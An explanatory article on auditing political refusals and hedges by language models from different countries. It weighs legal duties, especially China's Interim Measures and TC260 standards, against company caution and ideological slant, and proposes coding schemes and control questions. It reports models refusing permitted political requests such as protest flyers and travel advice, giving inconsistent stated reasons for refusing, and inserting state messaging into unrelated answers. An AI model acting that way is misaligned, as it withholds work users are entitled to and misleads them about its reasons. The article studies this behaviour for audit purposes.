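# Telling Legal Caution from Ideological Alignment When Comparing AI Models Across Countries

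## What a refusal or a hedged answer can mean

Large language models from the United States, China, France, Russia and several other countries often respond differently to the same political question. For example, one writes a page about an imprisoned dissident, while another returns only an apology. Researchers count apologies, error messages and stock replies as refusals. A hedge is an answer that engages with the question but avoids a position or surrounds it with qualifications. Audits that compare models across countries count refusals and hedges, and some also record omissions (relevant facts that an answer leaves out without saying so) and stance (the side an answer favours). Explaining a refusal is harder than counting it, because a legal duty, a company's fear of trouble, a political slant and a gap in the training text can all produce the same wording.

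The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) illustrates the problem. In March 2026, the Board, an independent body of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, used an internet address in Australia to ask ten commercial models for protest flyers against various political leaders. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. One refusal included the explanation that such material "can be viewed as sensitive or illegal in certain jurisdictions, including China".

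At face value, the reply is legal caution. Nothing suggests that Chinese law bound anyone involved, since the request came from Australia and ran on servers mainly in the United States. But Meta, like most developers, tells its users not to violate local laws, and a model trained with that rule in mind might avoid anything close to a violation. Legal caution makes the results for Turkey hard to explain, however. The Board chose Turkey as one of five countries that actively punish criticism of the authorities, yet Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against President Erdoğan.

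A trained slant in favour of the Chinese leadership would explain the contrast between Xi and Erdoğan, but it fits badly with one of the model's opinions. When asked whether to support the Chinese Communist Party, the model answered no and cited repression in Xinjiang and Tibet. Its answer that there were no good reasons to protest against Xi fits such a slant better.

The remaining possible explanation is that the model is imitating its training text. Text about Xi, or about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia (whom the model also refused to criticise), may mention the danger of insulting them so often that the model repeats the warning whenever a prompt names one of them. If such warnings are rarer in text about Erdoğan, imitation would explain the whole pattern. This is a guess, and checking it would require access to Meta's training data.

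The reason a model gives for refusing or hedging is not enough to show whether it is acting from legal caution or ideological alignment. The Board warns that these stated reasons are unreliable, and its transcripts support this. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write one flyer against Erdoğan, citing a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote the flyer against Donald Trump all five times.

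### How an answer is made

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they use an enormous body of text to adjust the model's internal numbers, or parameters, until it predicts the next word well. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. They also train it to decline some requests at this stage.

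The provider is the company that offers the finished model to users. It may be different from the developer. In the Board's test, for example, Google's cloud service ran Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A provider can put instructions, called a system prompt, before every question. It can also add a service filter, which is separate software that blocks questions before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user.

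There is evidence of political influence at several of these stages. For pretraining, *Meta Oversight Board study* (Tang, 2026) describes an experiment on ChatGPT by Hannah Waight and other scholars at American universities. In English, the chatbot answered that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers attribute such differences to Chinese-language text that the state has already shaped, and they found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots. Missing text also affects pretraining, since decades of deletion have largely removed some subjects, such as protests, from the available Chinese text (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*).

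Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, put more weight on post-training. They tested the base and post-trained versions of seven models that anyone can download. Each version read about invented disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a stray military aircraft, and had to pick the country that acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, while the post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven models, post-training moved the answers in the direction associated with the developer's home country or region.

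Seven families is a small sample, and a simple count of six out of seven is not statistically significant. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that a base model may have preferences that a forced choice does not reveal. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) finds nearly the opposite for partisan slant in American politics. In Llama 3.1, post-training made the model neutral on the surface but left the underlying partisan structure intact. It seems safest to conclude that pretraining and post-training both matter, and that how much each contributes varies by topic and model.

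Filters work more crudely. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes an external risk control system that the company runs on its official service in addition to the model's training. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) encountered such filters by accident. They blocked 18 of 23,736 attempts by models from Chinese providers to answer questions about company reports, mostly because the accompanying documents named Chinese political leaders. A passing mention of the Hong Kong protests in Ralph Lauren's annual report triggered two providers' filters, even though nobody had asked for a political opinion.

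In the flyer example, the Board had switched off the cloud companies' optional filters and used a bland system prompt that told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. Llama 4 Maverick's refusal therefore most likely came from its training, but the output doesn't show whether Meta intended it.

### Six explanations and where they overlap

Legal compliance means withholding or shaping an answer because a rule that binds the provider in a given jurisdiction requires it. Legal caution means withholding more than any binding rule requires, because of a perceived legal risk to the provider or the user. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because many of the rules are vague. For example, China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI prohibit content that undermines "national unity and social stability", and no company can say exactly what that covers.

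Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, apply collateral censorship, an older idea from media law, to model refusals. If the state punishes a company for letting through too much but never for blocking too much, the company's safest policy is to block more than it has to. Pan and Xu may have encountered an example when DeepSeek refused to give them travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect that a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong caused the refusal.

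General risk aversion means refusing or hedging to avoid controversy, harm or bad publicity, whether or not a law is involved. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will write political claims on request, gives a fairly clear example. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the requests for claims critical of China but only 70% of the benign ones. A model that was protecting China would show the reverse pattern. Sensitivity to wording can also suggest risk aversion. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more often as questions became more provocative, as safety-trained models usually do, while Chinese models refused questions about Tiananmen however mildly they were phrased.

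Ideological alignment is a systematic tendency of answers to favour the positions of a state, a party or a political outlook, whatever its origin. Inherited training-data bias is a slant or a silence that a model picks up from its training text without anyone choosing it. Lack of knowledge means the model lacks the information to answer, which is more common than one might expect in audits that ask about minor politicians. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* that some responses they had counted as refusals merely stated that the model did not know the person.

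These causes enter at different points:

- Legal compliance can enter anywhere. The Chinese measures cover the lawfulness of training data and the screening and retraining of models, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Chinese moderation as a legal mandate that companies carry out through both training and filters.
- Legal caution and general risk aversion are company decisions. They enter mostly through post-training, system prompts and filters, although a nervous developer can also drop text before pretraining.
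- Inherited bias and lack of knowledge begin in pretraining. Post-training then affects whether ignorance comes out as an admission or as an invention.
- Ideological alignment can come in at any stage, on purpose or as a side effect of training for something else.

Of the six terms, compliance, caution and risk aversion are reasons for withholding an answer, while ideological alignment is a pattern in the answers that any of the other causes can produce. Showing that a model favours a government's positions therefore does not rule out a legal explanation.

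Legal caution and ideological alignment overlap most plainly in China, where the law itself prescribes an ideology. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a provider that obeys will produce ideologically aligned answers, and it makes little sense for an auditor to ask whether those answers show legal caution or ideological alignment. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,303 questions in Chinese and judged the answers against the country's content rules. Chinese models conformed more often than the others in all six categories. Their lead was largest on the constitution and socialist core values, and smaller on commercial legality, where the norms are much the same everywhere.

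A model's answers can conform to a law that had no part in shaping them, so conformity alone doesn't establish motive. In the same results, five of the eleven non-Chinese models also passed the threshold. Claude 4.5 conformed in 98.3% of its answers, slightly above Qwen3's 98.0%, though Anthropic is unlikely to have tuned Claude to the Chinese constitution. Cui and colleagues note that some high scores come from refusing ambiguous questions, and refusing a delicate question out of general risk aversion breaks no Chinese rule.

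### Three meanings of "censorship"

Much of the literature files all of this under "censorship", and researchers do not agree on what the word covers.

Pan and Xu use "censorship" narrowly, to mean "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion". Under this definition, a refusal that no government required is not censorship, however political the topic. Readers cannot tell from a model's output whether a refusal meets the definition, because the output does not show whether a government required it. Pan and Xu measure refusals, short answers and inaccurate answers, and they state that their comparison does not establish a causal link to regulation.

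Noels and colleagues first define censorship as the "deliberate restriction, modification, or suppression" of outputs, which requires intent. They drop that requirement in a footnote, on the reasonable ground that an outsider usually cannot assess intentions. They call any explicit refusal on a political subject "hard censorship" and the omission of a widely reported detail "soft censorship". They therefore count the models that did not know a politician as censoring, at least provisionally.

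In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) define censorship as refusals that arise from the political sensitivity of the request. To isolate these, they extracted the topics from 3,600 politically sensitive prompts and put them into a neutral template that asks whether the model can answer questions about those topics. They count any refusal of this masked version as censorship. They also compute a susceptibility score, S = 1 − R<sub>c</sub>/R<sub>r</sub>, where R<sub>r</sub> is the refusal rate on the original prompts and R<sub>c</sub> is the rate on the masked ones. A model that refuses 40% of the originals and 10% of the masked versions scores 0.75.

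Yadav and colleagues treat a refusal that persists after masking as censorship. Elsewhere they write that a drop in refusals after masking also suggests censorship, because it shows that the political wording was the trigger. Under these two readings, almost any model that refuses political prompts would be judged to censor, so the finding that most models perform "some form of censorship" follows largely from the set-up. A model that refused because it lacked information on the topic, or because it generally avoids discussing politics, would be judged the same way.

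Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether American models censor from the same transcripts, depending on how they define censorship. Noels and colleagues would call the refusal of the flyer against Xi hard censorship. Yadav and colleagues' definition would probably cover it too, because the political target seems to have triggered the refusal. Pan and Xu would count it only if someone showed that a government had required it, and no one has.

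Some definitions of censorship are broader still. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the suppression of harmful content, so a refusal to explain bomb-making would count as censorship. Public commentary also tends to use the word loosely. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes the Board's findings as censorship but also grants that their cause is unresolved. The Board was more careful and wrote that the pattern "could constitute censorship-by-proxy". Audits can avoid this looseness by reporting refusals and omissions as such, and using "censorship" only where the author has defined it and the evidence can support it.

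### What each cause predicts

The same answer can have several causes, so auditors change one condition at a time and check whether the answers change. The useful conditions are the target country (the one whose government the question concerns), the language, the user's location and the developer. None of them is decisive alone. For instance, a difference between target countries does not by itself show that a model's home government influenced its answers. Liu and colleagues found that American models refused 22.9% of requests for help with lawful political activity in China, but none of the otherwise identical requests set in a democracy.

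A difference between a model's answers in two languages is just as ambiguous. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found that Chinese prompts raised the share of answers with state-aligned framing from about 6% to 16%, by a similar factor regardless of the model's origin. This suggests that the models learned the framing from their training text. But *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that the Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions in English and refused questions on several of the same topics in Chinese, which looks more like a policy for a domestic audience.

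Models from different developers usually also have different providers, and legal duties fall on the provider. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 diverged from a group of mostly Western models on China-sensitive questions, but the copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not.

The predictions below assume that each cause acts alone, which it seldom does. They are tendencies, and a single exception refutes none of them.

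| Cause | Target country changes | Language changes | User's location changes | Developer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | Withholding follows the subjects that the binding rule covers | Little change, unless the provider enforces the rule mainly in one language | Change at the border, if the provider adapts its service by place | Similar behaviour among providers under the same law |
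| Legal caution | More withholding wherever the law punishes criticism, even if that law does not bind the provider | More withholding if the language suggests a user at risk | More withholding where the user seems exposed to prosecution | Differences between companies under the same law |
| General risk aversion | Similar withholding for equally heated requests | Little change | Little change | Differences between companies, with no clear national pattern |
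| Ideological alignment | Stance shifts in favour of one state or outlook | Depends on its origin | Little change | Often follows the developer's home country |
| Inherited training-data bias | Follows what the training text contains about each country | Large change, in the same direction for most developers | No change | Similar results from similar training text |
| Lack of knowledge | More failures on obscure countries and people | More failures in languages with little training text | No change | Fewer failures in larger models |

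## Establishing what the law requires of each provider

Suppose a chatbot refuses 40 of 100 political questions. If the law where it operates forbids answering any of those 40, the provider may simply be complying. If the law forbids answering only 10 of them, the other 30 refusals need another explanation, such as legal caution or a political slant. The refusal rate is 40% in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell them apart without first establishing what the law requires.

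The relevant law is the law that binds the provider when it serves a particular user on a particular date. It may differ from the law of the developer's home country, and often differs from that of the country the question is about. The date can matter too. ChatGLM, one of the Chinese models Pan and Xu tested, came out before China's main rules took effect.

### China's Interim Measures

China is the easiest country to start with because it has written rules specifically for chatbots. The main text is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold core socialist values and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes ethnic hatred or spreads false information. It also requires providers to make their output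 more accurate and reliable, so a made-up answer to a sensitive question may not comply either.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, a heavier burden than that of a platform hosting what other people write. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities.

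Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Article 21 leaves most penalties to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Criminal liability is also possible.

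Under Article 2, these requirements apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. The Measures therefore don't cover a chatbot that a Chinese company offers only abroad, or a Chinese open-weight model that an American cloud company runs for foreign customers. Pan and Xu write that the Measures require government approval of all Chinese models before release, but the text exempts companies and universities that develop models without offering them to the mainland public.

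Under Article 22, anyone who provides a service through a programming interface is a provider, so the rules apply to companies that sell other software companies access to their services. The rules also apply to foreign companies. Article 20 lets the regulator have non-compliant services from abroad blocked, and Apple has completed a filing for Apple Intelligence, according to a headline listed in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

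Even when Article 2 puts a service outside the Interim Measures, a developer in China is still subject to the criminal law and to other rules on online content, wherever its customers are. The Measures do not mention publishing a model's weights, which people inside and outside China can download, so it is unclear whether they apply to it.

### Filing and enforcement

The filing system has grown quickly. Providers completed 238 filings in 2024, by the official count that Pan and Xu cite, and another 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had also registered 955 applications that call a filed model instead of running their own.

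The same notice requires applications to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. An auditor can record the number to document that the service was operating under the Chinese rules at the time of the test. A missing number is weaker evidence that the rules don't apply, since the service may be breaking them.

Chinese regulators enforce the rules partly through campaigns. Xinhua's *China launches special crackdown on abuse of AI technology* (2025) announced a three-month campaign whose first phase included removing unauthorised AI applications. By late June 2025 regulators had dealt with more than 3,500 products, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). Much of this work concerned face-swapping, cloned voices and missing labels. But the regulator, in an account quoted by Pan and Xu, also credits companies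 such as 360 with getting better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". Pan and Xu also cite a Carnegie Endowment finding that the regulator's audits of language models focused on how the models respond to politically sensitive queries.

A second, larger campaign began in April 2026. Its first phase targeted unfiled models and weak filtering, among other things, and dealt with more than 14,000 products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Companies responded with technical changes. For example, Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and Zhipu added checks for conversations in which the user's intent reverses after several turns.

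These reports are weak evidence about what political content the law forbids. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) describes seven types of punished conduct, including vulgar remakes of classic novels, fake disaster footage and sexual content from AI agents, but none is a chatbot's answer to a political question. A provider reading the list would learn that weak filters are dangerous, but not which political answers are illegal.

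### A minimum and a maximum for refusals

The technical standards are more specific. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, to support the filing process. It requires each provider to build two banks of test questions, with at least 500 questions in each.

One bank holds questions that the model should refuse. It must cover 17 risks, including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image and several kinds of discrimination. The second bank holds questions that the model should not refuse, and it must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs. The provider draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first bank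 and no more than 5% of those from the second.

A model that refused every political question would therefore fail to comply, even in China. When DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Great Wall, it refused a question on geography, which is on the list of subjects that models should answer questions about. No rule required that refusal, though a single one like it fits within the 5% allowance.

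GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, succeeds TC260-003. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), keeps the two question banks and both thresholds but moves them to an appendix labelled "for Reference". The main text still requires providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and adds that "all other questions shall be answered". The "T" marks a recommended standard, but this one is meant to support filing decisions, so providers have good reason to follow it. The translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

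One reason not to rely too heavily on the 5% limit is that providers build the question banks themselves. A company could fill its permitted bank with easy questions about dynasties and food, pass the test, and still refuse most questions a foreign researcher would ask. The published thresholds therefore can't be applied directly to an outside audit. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused about 36% of their questions in Chinese, but this doesn't show that it broke the standard, because they deliberately asked about many events that the state suppresses.

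The second is an exception for specialised models. The provider of a medical chatbot, for example, may leave irrelevant subjects out of the permitted bank, but those subjects then go into the forbidden bank. Such a chatbot would be following the standard if it refused every question about Chinese history. An auditor should compare general-purpose services with each other and treat specialised ones separately.

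The standards also affect how a test runs. Under TC260-003, a provider may suspend service to a user who enters illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard keeps this rule but lets the provider set the threshold. An auditor who sends a hundred sensitive questions from one account may trigger a suspension, and later refusals would then reflect the account's history more than the questions.

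### How other countries differ

Most countries have no comparable rules for chatbots. Their older speech laws apply instead, but how these laws bind an AI provider is often uncertain. The statutes and penalties below were in force in 2025, and an auditor should check the version in force on the day of the test.

Insult laws are the nearest equivalent for questions about leaders. Section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code sets a sentence of three to fifteen years in prison for each offence of defaming, insulting or threatening the king, queen, heir or regent. Cambodia added a similar crime in 2018, with a sentence of one to five years. Article 299 of Turkey's Penal Code sets a sentence of one to four years for insulting the president. In July 2025 a court in Ankara applied this kind of law to a chatbot, blocking access to some output from xAI's Grok after it produced insults against President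 Erdoğan.

Researchers need to check whether such laws are enforced as well as whether they exist. The Oversight Board cites a UNESCO count of 160 countries where defamation is still a crime, many of which do not actively enforce those laws. Coding from statutes alone would mark most of the world as restrictive. The Board therefore classed a country as restrictive only if it found both a law and evidence of enforcement.

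German law prohibits particular kinds of content but permits most political criticism. Section 130 of the Criminal Code covers incitement to hatred and the denial of Nazi crimes, so a leaflet denying the Holocaust plainly raises a legal problem that a flyer against a chancellor's pension policy does not. But denial is an offence only if the person acts publicly or at a meeting, and a chatbot's private answer to one user may not meet that condition. The legal position can therefore depend on whether the user asks for an explanation or for a leaflet to hand out.

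Since March 2022, Russia has punished "discrediting" the armed forces and spreading "false information" about them. The wording is vague, but court decisions have made parts of it fairly concrete. In December 2022, a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for a broadcast about the killings in Bucha. A Russian provider whose model is asked for a similar text would have little doubt about the risk. The State Duma also passed a bill on AI regulation in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. An auditor also needs to check what duties the bill places on providers.

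In the United States, the First Amendment protects criticism of political leaders, and no federal rule requires a chatbot to refuse to write it. Defamation, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, is a more realistic legal risk. In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned that its output might be wrong. The ruling gives American providers a legal reason to hedge factual claims about real people, but little reason to refuse to write a flyer about a president's policies.

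A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order sets a condition for government contracts and does not regulate what chatbots tell the public. Merits & Tree also list a July 2026 draft policy statement in which the Federal Trade Commission addresses the manipulation of AI output. The draft is not binding, but a final version could matter for audits because it might give providers a legal reason to change how a model answers without giving them one to refuse.

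Providers' own terms usually require users to obey local law, but they do not change the legal baseline. They put a duty on the user and create no law, so a refusal based only on them counts as legal caution.

### A coding scheme

An auditor can turn these rules into data by giving every combination of prompt, provider and place one of three codes:

- "Refusal required" means that a rule in force binds this provider when it serves this place, and that the wording of the rule, or published decisions applying it, clearly cover the requested content.
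- "Unclear" means that a rule binds the provider but may not cover the content, or that it covers the content but may not bind the provider.
- "No restriction" means that no rule binding the provider in that place stops it from giving the answer.

The record for each code should include the date, the article of law and a sentence of reasoning. Ideally, two people with legal training would assign the codes separately, before anyone has seen the models' responses, because coders who know what a model refused may be tempted to find a law for every refusal.

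Two requests show how the scheme works.

| Request | Provider and place | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A protest flyer criticising the Thai king | A US provider with an office in Thailand; user in Bangkok | Refusal required |
| The same flyer | The same provider; user in Brisbane | No restriction |
| "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?" | A Chinese open-weight model on its developer's service in mainland China | Unclear |
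| The same question | The same model on a US cloud; user outside China | No restriction |

In Bangkok, Section 112 covers the content. It mentions insults but not criticism, though Thai courts have applied it to protest speech. In 2023, the lawyer Arnon Nampa was sentenced to four years in prison for a speech at a 2020 demonstration. Thailand's Computer Crime Act also makes service providers liable if they cooperate or acquiesce in such an offence. If the provider had no office or staff in Thailand, "unclear" would be the better code, because the Thai authorities might have no practical way to enforce the law against it.

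In the Brisbane case, Australia has no law against criticising a foreign king, but Thailand claims jurisdiction over this offence under its Criminal Code even when someone commits it abroad. In 2011 a Thai court jailed Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American, for posting translated parts of a banned royal biography while living in Colorado. He was arrested on a visit to Thailand. A provider with staff in Bangkok might reasonably worry about this.

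"No restriction" still seems right for Brisbane, because worrying about a foreign court is what legal caution means. An auditor who disagrees could use "unclear" if they do so for every law written to apply abroad. When the Oversight Board requested a flyer against the Thai king from an Australian address, Gemini 3 Pro declined to write anything that "violates lèse-majesté laws". Social media companies have often complied with such laws by blocking content only in the country concerned, so a provider can obey Thai law in Thailand without applying it to Australians.

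The Tiananmen question is harder, and its code for a service in mainland China is "unclear" because the law restricts what the answer may contain without plainly requiring a refusal. The Interim Measures clearly bind the provider, and the state has long suppressed frank accounts of the killings. But the question is a neutral one about history, which is on the list of subjects that models should answer questions about. A short reply in the government's own terms would probably satisfy the rules, and a refusal might too. If the user instead asked for a leaflet calling on people to mark the anniversary by overthrowing the Communist Party, the code would be "refusal required", since Article 4 expressly prohibits inciting subversion.

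The Interim Measures do not apply on the US cloud, and American law does not prohibit the answer, so if the model refuses anyway, no law required that refusal. Chinese law may still be the cause, since the developer may have trained the model to satisfy the Chinese regulator and then published the same weights for everyone. The code describes only the provider's legal duty when the model answers, and an auditor should not read it as an explanation of the model's behavior.

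### When the law is vague

Coders will often have to choose "unclear" because the laws are vague, and better research can only partly fix this. In the Chinese standards, the national image appears in both question banks because models should answer questions about it but refuse requests that would harm it. Coders therefore have to consider the answer a question invites, not just its topic, and two competent lawyers could easily disagree about what that answer is.

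A provider has the same difficulty, with more at stake. TC260-003 requires at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, to sign an in-house safety assessment. On paper, refusing too much and refusing too little both count against the company. This complicates Liu and colleagues' argument about collateral censorship, which assumes that the state never punishes a company for blocking too much. Their assumption may still hold in practice. The official reports on the 2026 campaign describe action against weak filtering and illegal content but mention no company that had to correct excessive refusals.

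When such a provider refuses a borderline question, the refusal can be both compliance and caution. The company's lawyers may believe that the law requires it, and no court or regulator may ever say whether they were right. A regulator can also tell a company privately what it expects, and an outsider would then mistake a direct order for legal caution. The Oversight Board has asked AI companies to disclose government requests that affect model output, including informal ones. Such disclosures would let auditors settle some of these cases.

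Until then, an auditor can only report a range. Suppose an audit finds 200 refusals, of which 60 fall under "refusal required", 90 under "unclear" and 50 under "no restriction". Between 50 (25%) and 140 (70%) of the refusals went beyond the law, depending on how many of the unclear ones it required. A single figure would depend mostly on how the auditor chose to interpret a few vague phrases.

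## Choosing questions and comparing developers

After coding what the law requires, an auditor has to choose which questions to ask. Counting refusals on a list made up entirely of subjects that a government suppresses can't show why a model refuses, because the list has no other questions for comparison. If a Chinese model refuses far more of these questions than an American one does, the cause could be the law or a political slant. It could also be that the Chinese model refuses a lot of questions on every subject, or that it knows little about people whom censors have removed from the Chinese web.

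An auditor can add control questions for comparison, including less sensitive questions about the same country, equivalent questions about other countries, and harmful requests unrelated to politics.

### Control questions

Less sensitive questions about the same country test whether a model answers questions about that country badly in general. If a model refuses to discuss the Tiananmen killings but explains China's Charity Law, weak Chinese-language ability or limited knowledge of China is probably not the main reason for the refusal.

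*InfoOps Bench* used a looser version of this control for writing tasks, requesting social media posts that promoted 50 bland political facts, such as France's hosting of the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-documented claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the bland requests and 18% of the critical ones. Kimi K3 fell from 88% to 24%. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, fell only from 99% to 92%, a smaller drop than that of any OpenAI model tested. The bland facts came from many countries, so the two sets differ in the countries they concern as well as in how critical they are. OpenAI's models dropped by 12 to 18 points, which suggests that criticism alone accounts for some of the fall.

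Matched prompts avoid this problem by changing one feature at a time. Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful political activity on 18 policy topics, from the minimum wage to protest zones. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented towns. Kimi K2.6, for example, offered a practical framework for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the request was set in China.

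The rates for invented and foreign places are close, so China seems to be the exception. Without the invented towns, one could argue that 86% is the models' normal rate and that they treat famous democracies as unusually safe. But all the foreign countries were democracies, so the experiment can't show whether these models protect China in particular or would refuse just as often for Vietnam.

A question about another country is not always a neutral control. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 replaced much of the answer with Chinese official messaging about a third of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so about a quarter of the time, whichever country the question concerned. When asked how Australia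 sees the international order, Kimi soon praised the leadership of the Communist Party of China. Answers about food and geography did not have this problem, except when the questions were about Taiwan.

An AI model scored these answers, and each model answered each question only once per language, so the exact rates are uncertain. The problem is still serious because an audit that counted only refusals would record the Australian answer as a normal response and use it as a clean baseline. Auditors should read a sample of the foreign answers before relying on them.

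Harmful but non-political requests, such as help with breaking into a computer, show whether a model is strict about everything. Liu and colleagues paired 58 political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity, and calculated:

(Chinese refusal rate − US refusal rate on political requests) − (Chinese refusal rate − US refusal rate on non-political requests)

The result was 18.4 percentage points, so the Chinese models seemed stricter about politics in particular. But the comparison had only four models on each side. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, about a quarter produced a difference at least as large. When Liu and colleagues dropped GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared.

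The political requests in that comparison may have been wrong for its purpose. They were for help with things like coups, rigged elections and ethnic persecution. American developers also train their models to refuse such requests, so a specifically Chinese restriction would have been hard to detect.

Liu and colleagues' matched prompts also varied what the user wanted to do. Some requests were for help organising other people, and others were for help with solitary research or writing. Half of the requests supported the government. Averaged over all three settings, the Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise in support of the government and 24% of requests to write in support of it. Ideological alignment alone would lead a model to help with a peaceful rally in favour of government policy. Refusing looks more like compliance or caution under a system that regulates "social mobilization"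 whatever the cause. A question list containing only criticism of the government would not have revealed these refusals.

None of these controls works well when a model doesn't know the answer. One remedy is to ask about facts that any large model should know. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) does this with 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and Liu Xiaobo, and its instructions for generating the questions specify the best-known aspects of each subject. But such a set leaves out small local protests, which Chinese censors also suppress.

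Another remedy is to give the model a harmless task with the same material. Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models only to classify requests by how much fulfilling them would help people organise. The three models that never refused this task correctly labelled 95% of the solitary criticism as non-mobilising. Together, the four Chinese models had refused 42% of the requests for help with such criticism, so a failure to tell criticism from organising doesn't explain those refusals.

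### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

Pan and Xu used documented censorship to choose their questions, which is better than guessing what a government finds sensitive. They drew on events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's China reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. All 145 questions take the form "Please tell me about...", and their topics range from the Dalai Lama to a protest over lead poisoning in Jiangsu. But censorship of a topic does not by itself mean that a service has a legal duty to refuse questions about it. Most of the questions are neutral requests for information, so under the coding scheme in the previous section they would be "unclear" even for a service in mainland China.

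Thirty of the questions are less sensitive and concern subjects that the government allows people to discuss or publicises its own account of, such as Xi Jinping, the Charity Law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Pan and Xu chose them by judgment, then confirmed that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information on them. Some of the choices are debatable. Pan and Xu put the Great Chinese Famine among the less sensitive questions but not the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to it. The Chinese version of their famine question uses the official euphemism, "the three years of difficulty".

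The study tested nine models, seven from 2023 and two from 2025. It put each question to each model in 100 separate conversations, in a new random order each time, though some settings of Baidu's Ernie Bot have fewer than 100. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. It shows only the lowest randomness setting for models that were run at several.

| Model | Year | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
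|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60.2% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 36.5% | 22.6% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 31.7% | 17.7% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 9.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version (US) | 2023 | 2.8% | not measured |
| GPT-4 (US) | 2023 | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 (US) | 2023 | 1.3% | not measured |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 2023 | 0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o (US) | 2025 | 0% | 8.0% |

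Every Chinese model refused more often than every American one, and the difference between the two groups is large. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements and ethnic issues, and seldom on historical events, leaders and policies. The order of topics was much the same for the other Chinese models.

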